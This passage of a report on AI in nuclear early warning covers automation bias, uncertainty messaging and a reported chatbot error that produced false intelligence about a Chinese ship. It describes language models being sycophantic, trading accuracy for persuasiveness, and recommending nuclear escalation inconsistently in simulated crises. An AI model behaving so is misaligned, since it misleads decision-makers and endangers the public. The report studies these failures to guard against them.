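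Romeo and Conti see a tension between these results, because Buçinca and colleagues made people work harder while Vasconcelos and colleagues made checking easier. The two approaches can be compatible, since a person may need both a push to check and an easy way to do it. The type of error may also matter. In the meal experiment, the AI's explanation listed the ingredients it recognised, and the AI erred by leaving out the most important one. People had to notice a missing ingredient, which is harder than seeing a line cross a wall.

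The maze tasks were also designed so that every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible path. A real model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. In missile warning, an accurate list of evidence for an attack could still omit the fact that a radar that should have detected the attack detected nothing.

The review found that professional experience gave the best protection against automation bias, but did not eliminate it. In one study, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from about 80 percent to 20 percent, and that of highly experienced ones from 82 percent to 46 percent. Three other studies found no general deference to AI. Their participants, who included police officers, mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed.

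### Remedies that fit into three minutes

A crew has about three minutes between the first satellite detection and its report. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alien-medicine puzzles, time pressure raised the rate at which people followed bad advice from 41 to 59 percent when they saw the advice before answering. Under the same pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice followed bad advice 44 percent of the time. They took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw the advice first, and were about as accurate overall.

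A warning crew could spare 14 seconds, but they would already know the software's classification from the siren. A command could avoid this by using the same signal for every launch the sensors detect, including routine ones, and hiding the software's classification until an officer has entered their own. The software's classification should appear automatically after a short time, so that an overloaded officer could not delay a true warning.

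Answering first carries the risk of false confirmation, which *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (de Krijger, Sonnen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a wrong AI output reinforcing a pathologist's own wrong opinion. This could easily happen if an officer and a model both misread the same infrared picture, so their agreement should not count as a second source of evidence.

People may also keep a wrong first answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants generally kept their initial answers, but were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. An officer who had wrongly dismissed a real attack might therefore run out of time before accepting a correct warning.

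Other kinds of cognitive forcing are less suited to a deadline. A 30-second wait would use a sixth of the three minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. Written explanations take time to read and compare with the data, as the maze directions did.

A more promising display would show when each independent sensor should detect the missiles if the warning is true, and change colour if that time passes without a detection. Like the path through the wall, it would make a contradiction obvious. It would help little four minutes into an ICBM attack, because ground radars detect nothing until minute ten at the earliest. A second satellite viewing from a different angle could show sooner that the first had mistaken reflected sunlight for missiles, but it could not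 expose a fault in software that both satellites share.

Commanders can train operators on known failures and give them clear authority to object before an alarm, so neither takes time during one. Amoroso and colleagues warn that operators who override an AI face the same risk of blame that Petrov did. They also cite a press report in which one anonymous Israeli source described spending about 20 seconds on each AI-generated bombing target in Gaza before approving it. A source in an earlier report said superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced. If these accounts are accurate, the officers had formal authority to reject targets but little practical freedom to do so.

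### Speed, accuracy and human control

Amoroso and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to give nuclear decision-makers more time, because checking its output would use up the minutes it saved. They want treaties or national military manuals to require that people be able to assess and reject an AI system's output. Their argument is persuasive about speed, especially since satellites already transmit their data immediately, but it is weaker against AI that improves accuracy. Crews already have to check the existing software's warnings, and a model that gave fewer false ones would leave them with fewer to check.

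Their proposal to slow down high-stakes decisions is also harder to apply to missile warning than to the selection of bombing targets. Commanders in Gaza could have given their officers more time, but a missile's flight time limits how long a warning crew has. A command can still avoid basing irreversible action on a warning that its crew has not had time to check.

Scharre and Depp see opportunities and risks in adding AI to the nuclear chain of command. They welcome the November 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but call it a first step. A president could keep complete control over the launch order and still rely on a warning that nobody in the chain could check. A commitment to confirm every attack warning with separately processed data from another sensor would address that problem more directly.

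## Language-model briefings and persuasive confidence

A warning crew can check a radar track against satellite data. Leaders in a crisis get much of their information from written assessments, which are harder to check, especially if they leave out their sources. Intelligence staff have long written these assessments, and some now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to analyse reports and draft the text.

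### What a written assessment hides

Sensor displays often contain clues to a fault. In June 1980, for example, crews noticed that the number of missiles on their screens did not change as it would in an attack. A language model's briefing may not contain such clues, because its sentences can be just as fluent when the evidence behind them is weak.

Fluency and detail are reasonable signs of competence in a person, because someone who knows a subject can usually write about it more precisely. They are much weaker signs in a language model, which can generate precise details about things it has no information on. It can also generate reasons for its conclusion, and a reader cannot easily tell whether those reasons played any part in producing it.

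Summaries also drop sources and caveats. If an assessment passes through four summaries on its way to a president, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat will reach the president only 41 percent of the time. People drop caveats without AI too, as Petrov did when he reported a definite false alarm while feeling "50/50". But language models make it easy to add another round of summarising, and readers can't tell from a smooth summary that anything is missing.

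### The Chinese ship report

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst's report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and the error came from an AI chatbot, CNN reported that September (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

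Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how CNN's sources described the mistake. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official intelligence report, and circulated it.

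The formatting may have done as much harm as the original error, because it made an unchecked chatbot answer look like finished intelligence. Military readers are used to trusting that format because it normally means trained people have examined the evidence.

Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the operation. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that nobody has explained publicly why they looked again or how they identified the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system, though the reported access to classified databases suggests the latter.

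Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst seems to have made a commission error, but proving bias would require knowing what other evidence the analyst had and whether the chatbot expressed any doubt. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that even before AI, bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

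One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgment. A boarding could have led to a confrontation with China, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that either country's nuclear forces were involved. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and a reported targeting failure in Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

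This was an intelligence failure, not a false missile warning, so officials did not have to assess the report within a missile's flight time. Postponing the boarding would also have done little harm. A president who received an equally wrong paragraph nine minutes into a missile attack would have almost no time to question it.

False intelligence could still make a later missile warning more dangerous. In the earlier example, a crisis raised the chance that a satellite warning was true from about 1 percent to 78 percent. If a false briefing convinced leaders they were in such a crisis, they would be much more likely to believe the next false alarm.

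### How people judge a model's confidence

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested how well readers can tell when a model is right. They compared the model's confidence in an answer, measured from its internal probabilities, with the confidence of people who had read the model's answer and explanation.

People who saw the model's ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's own probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

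This suggests that some of the useful information about uncertainty exists inside the model but is lost in its prose. However, the researchers could check the model's confidence because the experiments used questions with known answers. There is no comparable set of nuclear crises for checking a model's estimate that an enemy is about to attack.

The wording of a hedge also matters. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Official reports usually avoid the first person, so software that converts a draft into official style could remove the kind of hedge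 that had the stronger effect.

*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". If the description is accurate, even an obvious warning may not be enough for some people, who also need a reason to act on their doubts.

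### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. Model size and tailoring arguments to each person mattered less.

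The models persuaded people mainly by giving them large amounts of information. The methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Conversations with the version designed to be most persuasive moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30 percent of that version's factual claims were inaccurate.

Effects on voters' choice of candidate can be smaller. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

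These figures do not predict how much a briefing would influence a president. The researchers told the models to persuade, the participants had little at stake, and changing an answer on a survey is much easier than ordering a launch. A staff officer would ask a model to inform, which might avoid some of the loss of accuracy.

Many people expect a good briefing to be dense with facts. In Blair's timeline, the head of Strategic Command has about a minute to brief the president. If a briefing made ten independent claims, each 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten were correct would be only about 35 percent. The president could not check them in that time, and might find ten claims more persuasive than just the two that mattered.

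### When the model agrees with its user

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. Developers train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people tend to favour answers that match their own views, so training can reward agreement over accuracy.

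A sycophantic model can mislead a leader without inventing anything. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an enemy is preparing to attack, and asks a model for signs of it. The model finds three, and the leader considers each one twice as likely before an attack as in ordinary times. If the signs were independent, together they would raise the estimate to 47 percent. But if the model would have found three such signs in any week, finding them is no evidence of an attack, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

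In a Princeton experiment, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to discover a hidden rule with the help of an ordinary chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that the chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as giving participants only confirming evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth" (quoted in Washington Technology).

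The KGB created a similar feedback loop with human officers, who sent Moscow the alarming reports it had asked for. That took weeks, and some officers complained. A model could repeat a leader's fears back as a well-organised analysis within seconds. If leaders also trust a model mainly when it agrees with them, as the European Leadership Network workshop suggested, its advice will rarely correct their mistakes.

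Staff could reduce the problem by asking about each possibility separately and keeping the leader's opinion out of the question. They could also have someone who does not know that opinion write the questions. These steps would not help if the leader kept asking until they liked the answer.

### Accurate information and the choice of options

Better accuracy would not remove every danger. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. They say it could do so by giving leaders more information, faster, and by worsening existing weaknesses in human judgment.

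One such weakness is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin's evidence is the survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about a war with Iran, described earlier.

| Nuclear option offered | Chose it |
|---|---|
| One strike, killing 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| One strike, killing 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| Both strikes offered together: the larger | 5.1% |
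| Both strikes offered together: either one | 40% |

A twentyfold increase in deaths barely changed support when people saw only one strike. Numbing can explain this, but so can the lack of a comparison, since a casualty figure is hard to judge alone and people evidently used a comparison when they had one.

Participants in this survey received no advice from AI, and all the casualty estimates they saw were explicit. The results support Slovic and Lin's argument that accurate information can still lead to badly distorted choices, but they do not show that AI would make the distortion worse. A language model could worsen it if staff used the model to produce a longer list of strikes, or reduce it if the model always included the choice not to launch and the long-term consequences of each option. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their worst impulses, and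 these would be useful whether staff or a language model wrote the list.

### What models recommend in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also examines the models' own choices. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The game sometimes simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew this had happened.

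Over 329 turns, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Under pressure, the models at most reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 percent. These percentages are based on very few games. Payne's totals imply that GPT-5.2 won none of four open-ended games and six of eight with a deadline. The deadline scenarios also involved different disputes, so the time limit may not have caused the whole change.

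In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation and offered five choices, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked each version of a question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

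The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of choosing no escalation, at 58 percent, but also the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 percent. A model choosing at random would have picked one of the two nuclear options 40 percent of the time, so all eight models picked them less often than chance. But the scenarios have no answer key, and some might justify a threat.

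The inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants advice. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. The researchers shuffled the order of the choices each time, which may account for some of the disagreement, but the order should not affect a recommendation about nuclear weapons. An official who asked once would see one answer with a rationale and could not tell that asking again might produce a different one.

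Three of the eight models recommended nuclear use more often when the scenario included sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. Some change could be reasonable, since a real threat to survival is relevant, but a frightened leader might describe a lesser crisis in the same words. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

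Neither study included a person who received the advice. Payne's models were trying to win a game, and the benchmark forced models to choose from a list. The studies can show that a model is unstable or sensitive to wording before anyone uses it, but not how often an adviser would pass on its answer or a president would follow it. Tao's experiment tested how 113 people responded to bad advice, but Tao had written the assessment in advance. A better test would give officials live access to a model during a crisis game, record what they asked and what it answered, and compare these officials with others who had only human staff.

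### What a model could add to a briefing

Language models could also correct some of the failures described earlier. Agahi expects advances in AI to improve how early-warning systems verify and present information. A model can process reports much faster than a staff officer, and it can list explanations the staff have not considered or generate arguments against the one they prefer.

Israeli intelligence in October 1973 could have used such help. Its analysts had days to reconsider their belief that Egypt was conducting an exercise. Someone could have asked a model to make the best case for war, list what an exercise and an invasion would each look like, and find the reports that distinguished the two. The analysts could have checked each point against the original reports instead of trusting the model's conclusion. They might still have dismissed the argument, as they dismissed human warnings.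 A model trained to be agreeable might also have made a weak case if they had told it what they believed.

Using a language model to argue against a hypothesis is also risky, because a fluent model could produce plausible innocent explanations for any troop movement, including a real preparation for attack. If staff used it only to challenge alarming reports, they might believe fewer false warnings but also dismiss more true ones. They would need to use it just as often to challenge reassuring reports.

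During a missile attack there would be little time to use a language model. Its summary might save the president some reading, but staff would have to check it against the sensor data before anyone relied on it. Such summaries would be much more useful in the preceding days, when leaders form expectations about whether an attack is likely.

The Chinese ship case suggests that every claim in an AI-assisted report should link to the original evidence, and that each later summary should keep the link. A link to the ship's manifest would at least have given officials something to check. Labelling the report as AI-assisted would also help, since officials apparently learned of the chatbot's role only just before the boarding. But in the aircraft experiments people treated human and AI advisers much alike, so a label alone might not make officials check the evidence.

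## How to tell a decision-maker what the machine does not know

Links to the original evidence help staff who have hours to check a report, but a president on a missile-warning call hears only a few sentences. One of them may include the word "confidence", which can refer to three different quantities. A listener who confuses these quantities may believe a false warning or dismiss a true one.

### Three meanings of confidence

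| Quantity | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | How strongly the signal resembles the attacks in the training data | Attacks are far rarer in reality than in the training data |
| Chance of attack | How likely the warning is to be true, given the base rate | Nobody knows the base rate |
| System confidence | Whether the sensors, computers and communication lines are working | Working equipment can still mistake something harmless for a missile |

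Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. Every attack produces a certain heat pattern, and so does one harmless event in 99. In the training data, 99 percent of the events with this pattern are attacks, so the model gives the pattern a score of 99 percent.

Suppose only one in 10,000 events at the warning centre is an attack. About 101 of the 9,999 harmless events will show the same pattern as the attack. An officer who sees a score of 99 percent is therefore looking at one of about 102 similar events, and only one of them is an attack. By Bayes' rule, the warning has about a 1 percent chance of being true.

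Engineers could adjust the score for the base rate, but they would have to guess that rate, and a guess that suited a quiet year would be far too low in a crisis. It would be more honest to report the strength of the evidence by saying that the pattern is 99 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event. The officer would still need to know how rare attacks are.

A system can report high confidence even when its input is false. A model given the simulated attack of November 1979 would have been right to give it a high score, because the simulation was meant to look like an attack. The opposite happened a month earlier at Mount Hebo, where a radar detected a real object but wrongly reported it as a missile. Odom wrote two days later that there was no evidence of a malfunction, and that the software should have been able to tell a decaying space object from a missile.

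### NORAD's confidence ratings

NORAD's computers gave national leaders warning messages and "NORAD confidence assessments", according to the GAO. Declassified documents and Blair's timeline show that these assessments did not always describe the same thing.

| What NORAD rated | Rating | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The data on the displays, 6 June 1980 | No confidence | Officers took no further alert steps |
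| The warning system, under the rules adopted after June 1980 | Medium or high | The Strategic Air Command could alert its bombers |
| The threat to North America, in Blair's timeline | Medium or high | Staff notify the president and call advisers |

In the last two rows, medium and high confidence lead to the same steps, so whether those steps happen depends only on the threshold between "no" and "medium". No public document gives a percentage for that threshold. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of attack justified sending bomber crews to their aircraft. An officer who thought the chance was 1 percent would have to choose between "no", which sounds too dismissive, and "medium", which sounds far too strong.

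The rule about the bombers is odd if "system confidence" meant that the equipment was working. At Mount Hebo, NORAD had repeatedly expressed high confidence in the system, so the rule would have allowed a bomber alert over a missile that did not exist. Officers may have had fuller definitions. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes a conference call to make sure every command understood the interim warning procedures, but the government withheld the procedures when it released the memo in 2025.

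Officials also disagreed about how much doubt should delay a precaution. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo to Carter, Brown (1980) explained that the United States no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to raise their alert status on any missile warning, "however unlikely" it later proved. That same month, the Joint Chiefs told commands not to raise their forces' readiness on computer-generated data unless sensor data confirmed the threat. Brown's approach protects the bombers if a warning is real, but it risks needless alerts that the Joint Chiefs' approach prevents.

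A later document separates the condition of the system from the assessment of an event. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a partly redacted Strategic Command instruction from 2011, which may since have been replaced. The instruction rates the coverage of each type of sensor as red, yellow or green. Green means that the sensors cover at least 75 percent of the threat area, so up to a quarter may be uncovered. A leader who heard "green" could wrongly treat a lack of detections as evidence that nobody had launched anything.

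The instruction also contains a script for regional warnings, which go to commanders overseas. The crew reports whether there was one launch or several, the country of origin and the areas at risk. The script as Hayes reproduces it does not include how likely the report is to be false or which sensors have detected nothing. Regional commanders accept more false reports in return for speed, and the warning centre can correct or cancel a report later.

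Strategic warnings, by contrast, are supposed to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks it is often misleading, "if not delusional", to design procedures around that expectation. Even the instruction states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", so a clearly worded warning may still rest on unclear evidence.

### Sherman Kent and Directive 203

Intelligence analysts have faced a similar problem when expressing uncertainty in words. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes an officer briefing on photographs of a new airfield in another country. The officer could state the runway's length as a fact, but said the airfield was "almost certainly" military and that it was "possible" the country would extend it for strategic bombers. Each statement was less certain than the one before, and "possible" gave the listener almost no idea of the odds.

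Sherman Kent ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the chance at about 65 percent, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

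Kent proposed giving each of a few phrases a fixed range of probabilities. Many colleagues disliked the idea, and his efforts "did not prevail", according to an introduction to the essay on the CIA's website. The US intelligence agencies later adopted something similar in their standard for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which was issued in 2007. Its 2015 revision contains the scale below.

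| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | Directive 203 phrase | Directive 203 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

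The directive also tells analysts to keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Likelihood is the chance of the event, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only "high confidence" and "attack".

The scale is too coarse for missile warning. "Almost certain" covers odds from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1, but in the earlier example a leader needed better than 99 to 1 before launching. At the low end, the chance of attack was 1 percent after an unconfirmed satellite warning and 0.01 percent after a radar failed to confirm it. The scale's lowest phrase covers 1 percent but not 0.01 percent.

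### Words and numbers

Readers interpret most probability phrases very differently. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described a similar test in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Twenty-three NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They broadly agreed on "better than even" and disagreed widely about most of the others.

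Publishing a scale does not solve this by itself. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the Directive 203 phrases on 924 people. With no guidance, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each phrase raised this to 66 percent. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note brought no substantial improvement, probably because many people did not look at them.

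In a study of climate reports across 24 countries, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same benefit from adding numbers. Their participants also tended to read probability phrases as closer to 50 percent than the writers intended. A president who did the same would take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the analyst intended, and "very likely" to mean a lower one.

These experiments support putting the number in the sentence itself. But a precise percentage can make a guess seem more reliable than it is, and it might sway officers as easily as a few words about testing swayed the West Point cadets.

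### Graded alarms

An alarm can also have several levels to show how likely a signal is. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while an automated monitor indicated this likelihood with colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared a graded alarm with an on-or-off alarm. People trusted the graded alarm more, followed it more, and did better with it on both the alarm task and a second task. They did best when they could also check the raw data.

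Grading warnings would help missile-warning crews set priorities but would create a new risk. The satellite described earlier gives one true warning and 100 false ones in a century. Suppose a graded version puts 90 percent of true warnings and 10 percent of false ones in its upper level.

| Alarm level | True warnings per century | False warnings per century | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
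| Upper | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| Lower | 0.1 | 90 | 0.1% |

Upper-level warnings deserve far more attention than lower-level ones, but most of them are still false. A crew that learned to ignore the lower level would miss one attack in ten. Signals were common enough in the laboratory for people to learn what each level meant, but missile crews could learn only that warnings at every level had so far been false.

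Uncertainty displays can help when time is short, at least for people who get quick feedback. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest saw its confidence change during the flight. This second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working. A missile crew could reconsider an early assessment if the display showed the evidence weakening. But nobody can try a nuclear launch and then reverse it, the way a pilot can change a response after feeling that the aircraft is not recovering.

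### What calibration can and cannot show

Probabilities and confidence levels are useful only if they are roughly right. A forecaster or model is calibrated if the statements it gives an 80 percent probability prove true about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To measure this, researchers group past statements by their stated probability and check how often those in each group proved true.

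They can also calculate a Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The score rewards calibration, but it also rewards telling likely cases from unlikely ones. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated, but no help in telling one warning from another.

The missile-warning record shows why neither measure is enough here. From 1977 to 1983, American command posts evaluated 999 possible threats, and none was an attack. An officer who put the chance of attack at zero every time would have earned a perfect Brier score, but would have missed any real attack. An officer who said 1 percent every time would have scored 0.0001, which is almost as good.

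The record can show that a 1 percent chance of attack was too high an estimate for an ordinary event in those years, but not whether 0.1 percent was also too high. If each event had independently had a 1 percent chance of being an attack, we would expect about ten attacks, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 23,000. At 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing none would have been 37 percent. The record can't be used to check whether warnings rated 90 percent would be true nine times in ten, because that would require many such warnings, most of them real attacks.

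Engineers can simulate attacks, but then they measure calibration against the simulator's assumptions. They can measure it much better on questions that arise every day. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, or thousands a year, enough to check how often the software correctly identifies a missile, its type or its launch site, at least in ordinary conditions. A warning message should therefore attach numbers to these judgments and avoid a precise percentage for the chance of a nuclear attack.

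### A one-minute warning message

The following message is an invented illustration. It imagines an officer speaking five minutes after a suspected ICBM launch.

> This may be a missile attack, but it is not confirmed. Four minutes ago, two infrared satellites detected five heat sources at one missile field. The satellites view the field from different angles, but the same software processes their data. No radar has detected a missile, and none could have done so yet. Sunlight on clouds could cause a false detection on one satellite but probably not both. A software fault or test data could cause one on both. No test is scheduled, but we have not ruled out a software fault. Bomber crews can go to their aircraft now. Radars should detect any missiles five to ten minutes from now. If they are working and have detected nothing by then, this warning is almost certainly false. We cannot give a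 reliable probability of an attack. We will report again in five minutes, or sooner if anything changes.

The message separates the three kinds of confidence. It describes the detections and the possibility of a shared fault, but does not give a probability of attack based on either. It also makes clear that the empty radar screens are not yet evidence.

On the earlier assumptions, the claim that the warning would be "almost certainly false" is true even in a crisis. On the day when a satellite warning was 78 percent likely to be true, a working radar that should have detected an attack but found nothing would cut the chance to about 4 percent. The claim would not be justified if the same attack had disabled the radar, so the officer must be able to confirm that the radar is working.

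This format would have exposed the November 1979 false alarm quickly, since the officer would have had to say that no satellite had detected a launch. It would have worked less well in 1983. Nobody seems to have known beforehand that Oko could register reflected sunlight as five missiles, so a list of known faults would probably have omitted it. A leader who hears that the crew has ruled out every known fault might wrongly conclude that the warning is true. The statement about what the sensors share is a better protection, because the leader learns from it that a single fault could affect all of them, even one nobody has seen before.

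The message could also lead the listener to dismiss a real attack. It contains several reasons for doubt, and an instructor who added the long record of false alarms would strengthen that doubt. The sentence about the bombers partly reduces this risk by giving the listener something useful to do before anyone knows whether the attack is real.

Time is a harder problem, because this message would fill the whole minute Blair allows for briefing the president. An officer would need to deliver it earlier, while staff were still reaching the president's advisers, and then follow it with a shorter version: two satellites, no radar yet, radar due within minutes. The full message also opens with "possible", one of the words Kent complained about, and telling the listener when the next evidence is due is more useful than any adjective.

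No published experiment appears to have tested a message like this. Researchers could give one group of officers only a rating of none, medium or high, and another group the full message. They would need to include both true attacks and false alarms in the scenarios, and count how often officers misjudge each.

### Would a leader use it?

Many officers would object that a frightened leader does not want a list of doubts. A president with minutes to decide might hear only "missile attack", or might take "not confirmed" as a reason to do nothing. After the Mount Hebo alarm, Odom wrote that the White House could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly, but the data were too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

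This is a good reason to keep the message short, but it should still include the uncertainty. If the officer does not report it, someone lower in the chain has to turn uncertain evidence into a definite verdict, as Petrov did in 1983, and the people higher up cannot tell how uncertain the evidence was.

There is also some evidence that officials can use numbers sensibly. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information than those given probabilities in words. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. The surveys also did not reproduce the pressure of an apparent missile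 attack.

The best way to make uncertainty usable is to decide before a crisis what evidence each action requires. A command could agree that detections by two satellites are enough to send crews to their aircraft, but that nobody will recommend a launch until a separately processed radar track confirms the attack. The officer would then report which of those conditions the evidence had met, and the president would not have to work out, with minutes left, which actions "medium confidence" justifies.
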